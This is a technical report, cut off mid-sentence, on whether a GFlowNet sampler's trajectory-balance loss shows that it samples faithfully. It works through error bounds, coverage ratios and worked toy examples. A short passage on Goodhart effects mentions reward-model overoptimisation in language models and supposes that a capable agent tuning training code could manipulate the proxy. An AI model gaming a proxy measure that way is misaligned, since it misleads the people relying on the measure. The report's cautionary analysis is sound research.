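# Using a sampler's training loss as evidence that it samples faithfully

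## The balance residual as training objective and as evidence

A sampler produces random objects with prescribed probabilities. Statisticians need samplers when a distribution covers too many possibilities to list. Since about 2021, researchers have built some from neural networks that assemble an object piece by piece. The best-known family of these is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Training a GFlowNet shrinks its balance residual, a quantity that equals zero everywhere only if the network samples correctly. That property makes it tempting to use the residual both to train the network and as evidence that the training worked.

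### Sampling when only relative weights are available

The user wants to sample from a target distribution that nobody can write down in full. For any object x, the user can compute a positive weight R(x), the reward, and wants x to come up with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects. Computing one reward may take little compute, but computing Z requires visiting every object. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) includes a drug-design task with about 10¹⁶ possible molecules. The user can therefore tell that one molecule should appear twice as often as another without knowing the probability of either. Statisticians call such a target unnormalised.

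Bayesian inference routinely produces targets of this kind. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is its prior (how plausible it was before the data) multiplied by its likelihood (how well it predicts the data), then normalised. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) uses this product as the reward, so that a GFlowNet trained on it samples hypotheses from the posterior. The survey *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) describes the same method for hypotheses that are graphs, and the "Scientist AI" proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists GFlowNet training among the ways to approximate a posterior over theories.

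Sampling hypotheses can reveal uncertainty that finding only the best one would hide. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two correlated quantities, A and B. Observation alone cannot in general settle whether A causes B or B causes A. With an even prior, a correct sampler returns both causal graphs about equally often. A sampler that had lost one of them would return the other every time, and its user would think the direction was certain when the data don't settle it.

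The classical tool for unnormalised targets is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts from some object, proposes a small random change, and decides whether to keep the change using the ratio of the two rewards, in which Z cancels. If run for long enough, the chain visits objects in the right proportions, but this can take exponentially long when the high-reward regions are tiny and far apart.

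Amortised inference moves that computation into training. The review *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) describes this as a large initial computation that repeated use makes worthwhile, since a trained GFlowNet produces each new sample in one short run of steps. However, *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows* (Brunswic, 2026) shows that the slow mixing familiar from MCMC returns as a limit on the speed of training. An MCMC chain also evaluates the reward at every step, as Raykov and Veiga (2026) point out in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*, whereas a trained GFlowNet only follows its learned policy. Nothing corrects its mistakes during sampling, so any assurance that it samples faithfully has to come from evidence about the trained network.

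### The residual, term by term

A GFlowNet begins with an empty object and adds one piece at a time. A trajectory, written τ, is the complete sequence of steps from the empty object to a finished object x. Many trajectories can end in the same object. In an online tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) give the example of a Lego boat, which can be built by laying the bricks in many different orders. The probability that the network produces x is hard to check directly because it is a sum over every trajectory that ends in x, and there may be exponentially many of them.

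Whitammer and colleagues get around the sum by dividing each object's reward among its trajectories and checking them one by one. For a trajectory τ that ends in x, the balance residual is

h(τ) = log[Z_θ P_F(τ)] − log[R(x) P_B(τ|x)]

with these ingredients:

- P_F(τ) is the probability that the network takes this trajectory. It is the product of the probabilities of the single steps, which come from the forward policy.
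- Z_θ is the network's estimate of Z, a single number that training adjusts along with everything else (θ stands for the trainable parameters).
- R(x) is the reward of the finished object.
- P_B(τ|x) is the share of that reward which belongs to this trajectory. It comes from the backward policy, a rule that starts from a finished object and gives probabilities for which piece went on last, which before that, and so on.

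The designer is free to choose the backward policy, P_B. A common choice is to make all possible previous states equally likely; another is to train P_B together with the rest of the sampler. Whitammer and colleagues note that for any fixed P_B, exactly one forward policy is correct. When an object can be built in only one order, as with text written from left to right, P_B equals 1 and drops out.

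A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a machine has failed and a hypothesis names exactly two of three candidate causes, a, b and c. The rewards are 6 for the pair ab, 3 for ac and 1 for bc, so Z is 10 and the target probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A half-trained GFlowNet picks one cause and then another. It picks b first with probability 0.3 and then a with probability 0.8, which makes P_F(τ) = 0.24. Its Z_θ is 10, which happens to be right. The pair ab has two possible orders, and the backward policy gives each of them half. With natural logarithms,

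h(τ) = log(10 × 0.24) − log(6 × 0.5) = log 2.4 − log 3 ≈ −0.22.

The negative sign means that the network gives this trajectory too little probability, here 80% of its proper share. The same calculation for all six trajectories gives:

| Order | P_F(τ) | Z_θ P_F(τ) | R(x) P_B(τ\|x) | h(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.30 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| b, then a | 0.24 | 2.4 | 3.0 | −0.22 |
| a, then c | 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.29 |
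| c, then a | 0.14 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.07 |
| b, then c | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.18 |
| c, then b | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.18 |

The trajectory in the top row has a residual of zero, yet the network produces ab with probability 0.54 (0.30 plus 0.24) when it should be 0.6. A zero residual on one trajectory doesn't show that the network produces the final object with the right probability, because another trajectory to the same object may have a nonzero residual.

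Detailed balance, an older, related objective, makes the same comparison for a single step from s to s′: log[F(s) P_F(s′|s)] − log[F(s′) P_B(s|s′)]. Here F(s) is a learned estimate of the total weight passing through a partial object s, and F(x) is set to R(x) for a complete object x.

Training usually minimizes the mean of h² over the trajectories in use, which this report calls the balance loss. Papers differ by a constant factor. Whitammer and colleagues use the mean square itself, as do Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, while Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply it by one half in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*. If the toy network generates the trajectories, so that each row of the table is weighted by its P_F, the balance loss is 0.033 without the factor of one half and 0.017 with it. Loss values can be compared across papers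 only after checking which convention each paper uses.

The mean also depends on the training distribution μ, from which the trajectories are drawn. In the basic algorithm of Whitammer and colleagues, μ is the network's own forward policy or a flattened version of it that explores more. The algorithm draws a trajectory, adjusts the parameters to reduce h² on it, and repeats until a running record of the same loss shows convergence. The paper that introduced the loss therefore already used it both to train the network and to decide when training had finished.

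### What it means to sample faithfully

A sampler is faithful if its distribution over finished objects is close to the target. Two measures of closeness recur in this literature.

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1, and for distributions over a list of objects it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. The toy network produces the three pairs with probabilities 0.54, 0.34 and 0.12 against a target of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its TV is half of 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02, or 0.06. This means that the probability it gives to any set of pairs is off by at most six percentage points. Raykov and Veiga trained several samplers on a 17-by-17 grid, which is small enough to compute the sampler's distribution exactly. On one target, every method found all 29 cells that the researchers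 counted as modes, but the TV was still between 0.17 and 0.21.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is the average, over objects drawn from p, of log[p(x)/q(x)]. It is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit. The order of p and q matters most when a sampler loses a hypothesis altogether, as in the example of A and B. Suppose the toy network never produced bc and split the remaining probability between ab and ac in the correct ratio of two to one. The TV would be 0.1. The KL divergence would be only about 0.105 with the sampler as p, because the average covers only objects the sampler produces, but it would be infinite with the target as p. Hu and colleagues add the two directions together, so their measure also detects a lost hypothesis. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) uses TV.

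### The guarantee at zero

The residual is useful because Whitammer and colleagues proved that if h(τ) = 0 for every complete trajectory, the network produces each object x with probability exactly R(x)/Z. A form of the converse also holds. If a network's learned quantities all belong to a correct flow, its residual is zero everywhere.

The theorem concerns every trajectory, while the loss is an average over trajectories drawn from a training distribution μ. Dall'Antonia and colleagues explain that, because squares cannot be negative, the average can be zero only if every residual is zero, provided μ gives every trajectory some probability. In the ideal case of zero loss, every such μ therefore singles out the same correct solutions.

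Reaching zero also requires a network flexible enough to represent a correct policy, and some networks are not. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) constructs simple targets over graphs from which no GFlowNet built on a standard type of graph neural network can sample correctly. If anything, this supports using the loss as evidence. By the theorem, such a network cannot bring the residual to zero on every trajectory, so a loss averaged over all trajectories would stay above zero and reveal the defect.

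### The case for reading the loss as evidence

Most training losses are hard to interpret in isolation because their minimum is unknown. A language model's loss on text cannot fall below the text's inherent unpredictability, which nobody knows. Variational inference, the closest alternative to GFlowNets, fits a distribution by minimising a KL divergence that it can compute only up to the unknown log Z, so the minimum of its loss is also unknown. The balance loss, by contrast, has a known minimum of zero for every target. Its square root is a typical log-ratio between the weight a trajectory has and the weight it should have, so a loss of 0.03 corresponds to a log-ratio of about 0.17, or a weight that is off by a factor of about 1.2.

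A second attraction is that a GFlowNet has no fixed training dataset to run out of. The standard reason to distrust a training loss is that a network can memorise a fixed dataset and score well on it while failing on anything new. Bengio, Malkin and Jain argue that GFlowNets largely avoid this problem, because the quality of training depends on how much computing power is available to evaluate R on many trajectories. They therefore see underfitting as the main danger, rather than overfitting. If each batch is new when the loss is computed on it, the training loss is already something like a test score.

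That argument answers the worry about memorisation, but it leaves open whether the new trajectories reach the places where the sampler is wrong. It also assumes that R is quick to compute, which often requires replacing it with an approximation. Jain and colleagues describe a molecule-design project in which the docking simulation took several minutes per molecule, so the researchers trained a separate neural network on 300,000 docking scores and used its predictions as the reward. New trajectories then took almost no time to score, but the residual measured faithfulness to the network's predictions, and it could be zero however wrong those predictions were.

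Another reason to use the residual is that the alternatives are impractical. Computing the TV directly requires the probability of every object under both distributions, and da Silva and colleagues observe that most problems have far too many objects for that. Comparing the sampler's output with genuine draws from the target is no easier, since an easy way to get those draws would have made the GFlowNet unnecessary. The residual requires neither. Its four ingredients are available for any trajectory after one pass through the network and one evaluation of the reward, and the training code computes the residual anyway.

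This is a respectable case, and it explains why Brunswic can call the training loss "the signal a practitioner watches". But the theorem behind it covers a loss of exactly zero, and no real training run reaches zero. Lei and colleagues say it is unclear whether observed loss values reflect how faithful the sampler is. In the toy example, a loss of 0.033 went with a TV of 0.06, and anyone can check both numbers because the problem has only six trajectories. With 10¹⁶ objects, only the loss would be available. That loss would be an average, which can hide large residuals on rare trajectories, and it would come from trajectories that the training procedure had chosen and had already used to adjust the network. What does a small but nonzero loss measured this way still show about the objects the sampler will produce?

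## What a measured residual implies about sampling error

A small residual limits the sampling error only when combined with another fact about the trajectories, which nobody measured. Lei and colleagues assume that the residual stays below a fixed bound on every trajectory. Hu and colleagues need only the average residual, but their result also depends on where the measured trajectories came from.

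### A ceiling on every trajectory

Lei and colleagues proved that if |h(τ)| ≤ c for every complete trajectory, then

TV ≤ 1 − exp(−2c).

The 2 in the bound appears because the proof uses the assumption twice. The assumption means that each trajectory's weight, Z_θ P_F(τ), is within a factor of e^c of its proper value, R(x) P_B(τ|x). Over all trajectories, the weights sum to Z_θ and the proper values sum to Z, so Z_θ is also within a factor of e^c of Z. Dividing the weights by Z_θ to get probabilities can therefore introduce a second factor of e^c, so the network gives each trajectory at least e^(−2c) times its target probability. The same lower bound holds for every finished object, because an object's probability is the sum over its trajectories. The two distributions therefore overlap by at least e^(−2c), and the TV, which is one minus the overlap, is at most 1 − e^(−2c).

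Detailed balance has a residual for each step instead of each trajectory. Step residuals add up, so a bound of c on each step gives a bound of Lc on the total, where L is the length of the longest trajectory. The limit on sampling error becomes 1 − exp(−2Lc).

| Ceiling on \|h\| | Limit on TV from Lei and colleagues | Tightest possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every trajectory | 0.18 | 0.05 |
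| 0.5 on every trajectory | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 on every step, up to 20 steps | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The right-hand column gives a tighter limit than the published one. The published proof uses the fact that no trajectory gets far too little probability. The limit drops to (e^c − 1)/(e^c + 1), with Lc in place of c for step residuals, if the proof also uses the facts that no trajectory gets far too much and that both sets of probabilities sum to 1. A target with two objects, one with residual +c and the other with −c, can reach this value exactly, so the limit can't be tightened further. In the toy network with three pairs of causes, the largest residual was 0.29, which gives a published limit of 0.44 and a tighter one of 0.14. The true TV was 0.06.

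Even the tighter limit is weak for step residuals. A ceiling of 0.1 per step still allows a TV of 0.76 over 20 steps, if all the errors have the same sign and add up to 2. Errors of mixed sign partly cancel, and if the total grew only with the square root of the length, it would be about 0.45. Theory doesn't settle which to expect. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) assumes square-root growth for one result and proves another bound with a factor that grows exponentially with length. It also analyses different losses, built on the ratio of the two weights minus one or on their difference, and Hu and colleagues point out that convergence results for one loss don't transfer to another. A trajectory residual is stronger evidence of faithful sampling than a step residual of the same size.

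Lei and colleagues say that checking the residual on every trajectory is intractable for realistic problems, and they offer a certificate based on random sampling instead. The largest residual in a training log can't replace the full check, because the log covers only the trajectories that training happened to draw.

### An average, and where it came from

Training logs report averages, so a bound that starts from an average is more useful. Hu and colleagues supply one. It compares two probabilities for each trajectory. The network produces τ with probability p_F(τ), which is just P_F(τ). The other, p_B(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ|x)/Z, is how often τ would come up if somebody drew x from the target and then drew a building order from the backward policy. The bound needs three quantities built from these:

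- c_ν is the sum of |p_F(τ) − p_B(τ)| over all trajectories. It measures the total disagreement between network and target, and it can't exceed 2, because each set of probabilities sums to 1.
- ν(τ) = |p_F(τ) − p_B(τ)|/c_ν is the share of that disagreement that falls on τ.
- The coverage ratio, sup ν/μ, is the largest value of ν(τ)/μ(τ) over all trajectories, where μ is the training distribution. If one trajectory holds 10% of the disagreement but makes up 0.1% of the training data, the ratio is at least 100.

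The theorem is then

KL(sampler‖target) + KL(target‖sampler) ≤ c_ν √(coverage ratio × mean of h²).

The left-hand side is the symmetric KL divergence, the sum of the two directions. For each trajectory, log[p_F(τ)/p_B(τ)] equals h(τ) plus a constant, log(Z/Z_θ). The constant cancels in the symmetric divergence over trajectories, leaving the sum of (p_F − p_B) × h. A wrong Z_θ therefore does no harm here, whereas it added a factor of e^c to the worst-case bound. Residuals matter only on trajectories where the network's probability differs from the target's. But the measured average is taken over μ instead of ν, which can understate the mean square by as much as the coverage ratio. The divergence between finished objects is never larger than the divergence between trajectories.

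Suppose the logged root-mean-square residual is 0.1, so the mean of h² is 0.01, and c_ν is at its maximum of 2.

- With a coverage ratio of 1, the symmetric KL is at most 0.2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard link between the two measures, turns this into a TV of at most 0.22.
- With a ratio of 100, the limit on the symmetric KL is 2.0, which allows a TV of up to 0.71.
- With an infinite ratio there is no limit at all.

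The loss is the same in all three cases. The best possible ratio is 1, which requires the training data to have exactly the distribution ν, and nobody arranges this in practice.

Setting c_ν to 2 is pessimistic when the sampler is good. For the toy network, c_ν is 0.14 and the coverage ratio is about 1.8 if the network itself generates the trajectories. The theorem then gives a limit of 0.034, compared with a true symmetric KL of 0.015. Setting c_ν to 2 would raise the limit to 0.49. The bound can be fairly tight, but only for someone who can compute c_ν and the ratio, which here required all six trajectories and the true Z.

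*Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) shows that the coverage ratio can be infinite even in a simple experiment. A network had to build sets of a fixed size by adding one element at a time, and the reward depended on which elements the set contained. The policy that generated the training trajectories could never pick one particular element. In the larger of two versions, sets without that element made up 90.62% of all possible sets, yet the network still learned the wrong distribution. A network trained with ordinary exploration (its own policy plus occasional random steps) learned the right one. The paper also proves that a suitable choice of set size and number of elements can bring the visited share as close to 100% as one likes. The percentage of objects visited can thus be very high while the coverage ratio is infinite.

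The same paper contains an earlier bound of this kind, in which the TV is at most roughly the square root of a mean squared log-ratio multiplied by 1 + χ², where χ² measures how far the distribution of training objects departs from a uniform one. Yu finds that the number of training samples needed grows with the largest ratio between a trajectory's target probability and its probability of being sampled. The three results use different losses and define coverage differently, but each contains a factor for important trajectories that training seldom draws. I think this agreement is better evidence that the factor is unavoidable than any one of the proofs.

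### Why the training log does not contain the coverage ratio

Hu and colleagues say that ν is infeasible to obtain in practice. One reason is that p_B contains the unknown Z. The larger problem, which would remain even with a good estimate of Z, is that the ratio has to be maximized over all trajectories, and it tends to be largest on those the log is least likely to contain.

Suppose one hypothesis has a target probability of 1% and only one building order, and the network produces it once in a million runs but produces all the others in the right proportions. The network generates its own training trajectories, and Z_θ has settled at the value that fits the other hypotheses. This one trajectory then accounts for half of the total disagreement, because the probability missing from it is spread over all the others. Its share of the data is one in a million, so the coverage ratio is 500,000.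 Its residual is about −9.2, but the trajectory is so rare in the data that the root-mean-square residual is only 0.009. Assuming a ratio of 1 would give an upper bound of 0.018 on the symmetric KL, but the actual value is 0.092, five times as much.

The logged loss would probably be even lower. There is a 90% chance that the hypothesis never appears in 100,000 logged trajectories, in which case every recorded residual is zero. This problem is separate from coverage, because the theorem is about the expected loss under μ, while a log contains the average over a finite sample. Hu and colleagues warn that good coverage alone doesn't justify treating the two as equal.

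If the training policy sometimes takes random steps, every trajectory has some chance of appearing, so the ratio is finite, but it can still be enormous. With ten options at each of 20 steps, purely random choices produce any given trajectory with probability 10⁻²⁰. Exploration aimed at neglected regions can do much better, but estimating how much better requires knowing which regions are neglected. μ also usually shifts as the network learns, so a smoothed loss curve averages over many training distributions, each with its own ratio. As Dall'Antonia and colleagues note, training can correct the balance only on observed trajectories, so the remaining errors are most likely to be in poorly visited regions.

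### What a flat loss curve implies

People look at the shape of the loss curve as well as its height, and may take a plateau as evidence that the network has learned what there was to learn. Hu and colleagues analysed what a plateau actually implies.

A small change to the network's parameters changes many residuals at once, in a pattern that depends on the architecture and the current parameters. Hu and colleagues split the residual into its best approximation by a combination of these patterns and a remainder orthogonal to all of them (with trajectories weighted by μ). The gradient of the loss depends only on the approximation, so when the approximation is zero, the gradient is zero and training stalls, however large the remainder is.

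One example is a graph target on which da Silva and colleagues showed that standard graph neural networks fail. The network starts from a graph with eight nodes, each joined to three others, and adds one edge to reach one of two final graphs, whose rewards are 0.1 and 0.9. A standard graph neural network can't distinguish the two additions, so it has to give each a probability of 0.5. In the experiment its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. Training such a network with trajectory balance can reduce the loss only by adjusting Z_θ, which moves both residuals up or down together. The loss is lowest when the residual is +1.10 for the graph with the low reward and −1.10 for the other. The gradient is zero there, and the loss, which is the average squared residual, stays at 1.21.

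The height of that curve gives the defect away, but somebody who looked only at its shape would see a network that had converged. Hu and colleagues express the relation between height and slope as

mean of h² ≤ ε̄² + ‖gradient‖²/λ,

where ε̄ is a ceiling on the size of the remainder during training. The constant λ is a floor on how strongly the residuals respond to changes in the parameters, leaving out changes that have no effect at all. A flat curve makes the gradient term small only if λ isn't tiny. When λ is tiny, the gradient can almost vanish while the network still has a large error that it could, in principle, remove.

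A companion theorem bounds the symmetric KL directly. The bound has a gradient term and a remainder term, and the coverage ratio multiplies the remainder under a square root. For a tabular model, which stores a separate parameter for every choice, the remainder is always zero, so an exactly flat loss implies a correct sampler if coverage is finite and the paper's other conditions hold. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for the neural networks people use, and the paper lists coverage and λ among the things that still need checking in practice.

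Their convergence rates give another reason not to stop training at the first plateau. With a fixed training distribution and suitable step sizes, the removable part of their upper bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T training steps, but the removable part of their upper bound on the symmetric KL shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. By the time the first has shrunk by a factor of 100, the second has shrunk by a factor of only 10. The loss can therefore appear flat on an ordinary plot while the bound on the sampling error still has room to fall substantially.

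### A high loss from a good sampler

A sampler can also sample faithfully despite a high loss, and Lei and colleagues give a clear example.

Suppose every partial object has g possible continuations and a finished object takes d steps, so the tree has g^d hypotheses at its leaves. All have a reward of 1 except one, whose reward is a tiny number ε, and the network samples from this target perfectly. New evidence then raises that hypothesis's reward to 1, while the network stays the same. The squared residual on its trajectory jumps from 0 to (log ε)² and stays at 0 everywhere else. The TV is only about 1/g^d, because the network is missing one of g^d equally likely hypotheses.

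With g = 10, d = 6 and ε = 10⁻⁶, there are a million hypotheses and the TV is about one in a million. The squared residual on the affected trajectory is 191, so if an exploration method includes that trajectory in a batch of 16, the batch loss is about 12. The toy network had a loss of only 0.033, but its TV of 0.06 was about 60,000 times larger. As ε approaches zero, the loss grows without limit while the TV barely changes.

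The paper generalises this to any set of rewards that increase after the network has learned the old ones. The TV is then at most the share of the total reward that is new. The peak loss depends only on the hypothesis whose reward has grown by the largest factor, however little that hypothesis contributes to the total. A high loss therefore proves that some trajectory has the wrong weight, but not that the sampler is bad. If that trajectory leads to a hypothesis somebody cares about, the error matters even when the TV is negligible.

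Something like this happens in real training runs. Lei and colleagues compared the largest loss in each batch with the sum of all the others and found that a single trajectory often dominated. This dominance generally increased with task difficulty. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 cells per side, spikes in this measure coincided with large swings in the training loss.

With 32 cells to a side, the loss spikes were smaller for trajectory balance because the network rarely drew trajectories from different clusters of high reward, and so seldom sampled the ones on which it was badly wrong. Its measured distance from the target (twice the TV) was 1.42 on the smaller grid and 1.875 on the larger. Some of that increase may come from estimating the distance with 100,000 samples on a grid of about a million cells. But detailed balance reached 0.67 on the larger grid under the same test, so sampling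 noise can't explain most of the gap. A calm loss curve is therefore compatible with a worse sampler, and a spike can mean that the network has sampled trajectories it had been missing.

### The same residual in different places

Both kinds of mismatch arise because a residual is a log-ratio, while the TV measures absolute differences in probability. An error of a factor of 1.5 gives the same residual on a trajectory that should come up half the time as on one that should come up once in a billion runs, but it adds far more to the TV in the first case.

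da Silva and colleagues worked out how much damage a given error does. They start with a perfectly balanced network whose total flow, the weight entering at the empty object, is F. They then push an extra amount δ through one partial object and let it run on to the finished objects that are reachable from there. The resulting error satisfies

δ/(F + δ) × (1 − p_below) ≤ TV ≤ δ/(F + δ) × (1 − p_min),

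where p_below is the total target probability of the objects reachable from that point and p_min is the smallest target probability among them. The lower limit applies when the extra flow spreads over those objects in proportion to their rewards. The error approaches the upper limit when the extra flow all ends up on the least likely one.

Suppose the extra flow is half of what should pass through the partial object, and it spreads in proportion to the correct flow. Every trajectory through that point then has a residual of log 1.5, or 0.41, and all the others have a residual of zero. The TV is 0.10 if half of the target probability lies below the point and 0.0005 if a thousandth does, a 200-fold difference with the same residual on the affected trajectories. The TV also depends on how the extra flow spreads. In the case with half of the probability below the point, sending all of the extra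 flow to one very unlikely object would raise the TV from 0.10 to nearly 0.20.

Ordinary detailed balance doesn't account for these differences, because it weights every step of a trajectory equally. On four benchmark tasks, da Silva and colleagues found that the loss was spread unevenly over the steps, in a different way for each task. They tried dividing each step's squared residual by the number of finished objects reachable after it. The TV then fell faster than with ordinary detailed balance for evolutionary trees and sets, and at about the same rate for sequences and grids. When Lei and colleagues later tested the weighted loss on their own 16-cell grid, it did far worse than the unweighted version, with a distance of 1.88 against 0.28. No choice of weights has yet made the loss a reliable proxy for sampling error. Weighted and unweighted losses also can't be compared with each other,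 even on the same network.

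## How training can lower the residual without improving the sampler

A network can have a small residual and a large sampling error even if it was never trained on the residual. Training on the residual makes this more likely, because it changes the parameters to lower the measured loss, and some of those changes leave the distribution over finished objects unchanged or make it worse.

### Goodhart effects when nobody is gaming the measure

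The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the best score also picks favourable noise.
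- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the relationship observed earlier no longer holds.
- Causal: somebody changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals takes advantage of the choice of proxy.

Here the goal is a faithful sampler and the proxy is a low balance loss. The regressional effect appears when people keep whichever version of a network has the lowest measured loss. The causal effect appears because training adjusts Z_θ and P_B, which enter the residual but are not used to draw samples. The extremal effect appears when a sampler has stopped producing some hypotheses, because the relationship between loss and TV in broad, half-trained samplers can then break down. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference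 between interpolation and extrapolation. An estimate of the noise is enough to correct a regressional effect, but an extremal effect involves a sharp change in behaviour that may not be predictable from earlier data.

The adversarial effect requires an agent, and an ordinary GFlowNet has no representation of the people who read its loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimising an imperfect learned reward, similarly set this effect aside because its models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy, but it warned that later systems might be. The effect could still occur with a GFlowNet if a capable agent wrote or tuned the training code.

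### Four hypotheses, two of them missing

Suppose four hypotheses, A, B, C and D, each have a reward of 1 and a single building order. Z is 4, and a faithful sampler produces each with probability 0.25. The trained sampler instead produces A and B with probability just under 0.5 each, and C and D with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷ each. Its Z_θ is 2.

For A and B, the weight Z_θ P_F(τ) is 0.999999 and the reward is 1, so the residual is about −0.000001. For C and D, the weight is 10⁻⁶, so the residual is −13.8 and its square, h², is 191. But the sampler draws C or D only once in a million runs, so the on-policy mean of h² is only about 0.0002. The TV is 0.5, because the sampler draws A or B with probability almost 1 instead of 0.5. The toy network with three pairs of causes had a loss about 170 times higher but a TV of only 0.06.

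The coverage bound of Hu and colleagues handles this case correctly if somebody supplies the coverage ratio. The total disagreement c_ν is 1, and a quarter of it falls on each hypothesis. C makes up 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the training data, so the ratio is 0.25 divided by 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500,000. The bound on the symmetric KL is then

1 × √(500,000 × 0.00019) ≈ 9.8,

and the true value is 6.9. Somebody who saw only the loss and assumed a ratio of 1 would calculate a limit of 0.014, which is 500 times too low.

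Making C and D rarer lowers the loss further. If their combined probability is q, the loss is about q(log q)², which goes to zero as q does. The TV stays at 0.5, and the symmetric KL grows. At q = 10⁻⁹ the loss is 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the symmetric KL is 10.4. So no threshold on the on-policy loss rules out this kind of failure.

The loss also depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the sampler's output. All four rows below describe the original sampler, with its TV of 0.5:

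| Z_θ | Source of the trajectories | Mean of h² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The sampler | 0.0002 |
| 4 (the true Z) | The sampler | 0.48 |
| 2 | The sampler, with 10% uniformly random choices | 9.5 |
| 2 | Uniformly random choices only | 95 |

### A training distribution that moves with the sampler

When a network generates its own training trajectories, there are two ways to lower the average of h². One is to shrink the residuals. The other is to make trajectories with large residuals less common, so that they count for less. In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues split the gradient of the loss accordingly:

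gradient of the average = average of (gradient of h²) + average of (h² × gradient of log μ).

Standard training uses only the first term. It treats μ as fixed while computing an update, then draws the next batch from the updated network, so μ changes anyway.

Leaving out the second term of the gradient protects the sampler. If an earlier version of the four-hypothesis sampler gives A and B probability 0.45 each and C and D 0.05 each, with Z_θ held at 2, the loss is 0.54, nearly all of it from C and D. Following the full gradient makes C and D even rarer. When each reaches 5 × 10⁻⁷, the loss has fallen to 0.0002, but the TV has risen from 0.4 to 0.5. The same thing can happen to any trajectory that has a small enough fraction r of its proper weight. Its contribution to the on-policy loss is proportional to r(log r)², which peaks when r is about 0.14. Below that point, making the trajectory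 rarer reduces its contribution.

From the same starting point, the standard update correctly makes C and D more common. Dall'Antonia and colleagues also analysed an idealised model with exact averages and a separate parameter for every trajectory, in which standard on-policy training always narrows the gap between the most overproduced and most underproduced trajectories. Standard training therefore has no built-in tendency to steer the sampler away from its errors.

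Real training, however, uses finite batches. Once the four-hypothesis sampler has collapsed, about 999 in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 trajectories contain neither C nor D, and those batches produce almost no update. Even with exact averages, the on-policy update for the forward policy follows the gradient of the KL divergence with the sampler as p, the direction that is barely affected by a lost hypothesis. In *f-Trajectory Balance*, Fawkes and Hartford (2026) tested how the choice of divergence affects training on a grid with a mode in each of its four corners. A sampler trained with a loss based on the opposite KL direction found more modes, and found them sooner, than one trained with standard trajectory balance. A sampler trained with a loss based on the Pearson χ² divergence got stuck in the first mode it found.

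*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) gives a simple case in which on-policy training takes a long time to find a missing mode. The network moves along a chain of 100 states and can stop at any of them. Stopping at either end earns a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere else earns 1, so Z is 300. An untrained network stops with probability one half at every state, so it almost never reaches the far end, and training then makes it stop at the near end more often. The network typically found the far end only after about 190,000 trajectories, and it had not converged after 200,000. A network that fitted the first 99 states perfectly and never reached the last would have a residual of zero on every trajectory it produced, with a Z_θ of 199 and a TV of 0.34.

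Random exploration is an unreliable remedy. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Avoid What You Know* that once a network has nearly collapsed, both its own choices and uniformly random steps may give the missing regions negligible probability. In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, standard trajectory balance with 10% random steps ended with an estimated TV of 0.639 on a target made of two concentric rings on a 31-by-31 grid. Dall'Antonia and colleagues propose putting the omitted gradient term back with its sign reversed, but only for trajectories with negative residuals, so that training reinforces those the network underproduces. Reversing the sign for all trajectories would also reinforce those it already overproduces. Their method lowered the estimated TV on the same target to 0.110.

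Hu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for training to keep its convergence rate while μ moves. The sensitivity of the loss to changes in μ, multiplied by the speed at which μ follows the network's updates, must be less than √λ. Here λ is the lower bound on how strongly the residuals respond to the parameters. Exploration and replay can reduce the sensitivity, and delayed updates can reduce the speed. As with their bound for a flat loss curve, λ and the coverage ratio would still need checking in practice.

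To check whether a falling loss comes from a shift in μ, the user can save a batch of trajectories early in training and later recompute their residuals with the current network. In the example that starts with C and D at 0.05, the on-policy loss falls from 0.54 to 0.0002, while the loss on the saved trajectories rises from 0.54 to 19.

### Error absorbed by Z_θ, P_B and the flows

Z_θ usually adapts faster than the policies do. Whitammer and colleagues found it helpful to give Z_θ a higher learning rate, and Dall'Antonia and colleagues made it ten times higher on the two-ring target. For the collapsed four-hypothesis sampler, lowering Z_θ from its true value of 4 to 2 cuts the on-policy loss by a factor of about 2,500 without changing any output probability. It also doesn't steer later training towards C and D, because in on-policy training Z_θ cancels out of the average update to the forward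 policy. A better-fitting Z_θ only makes that update less noisy.

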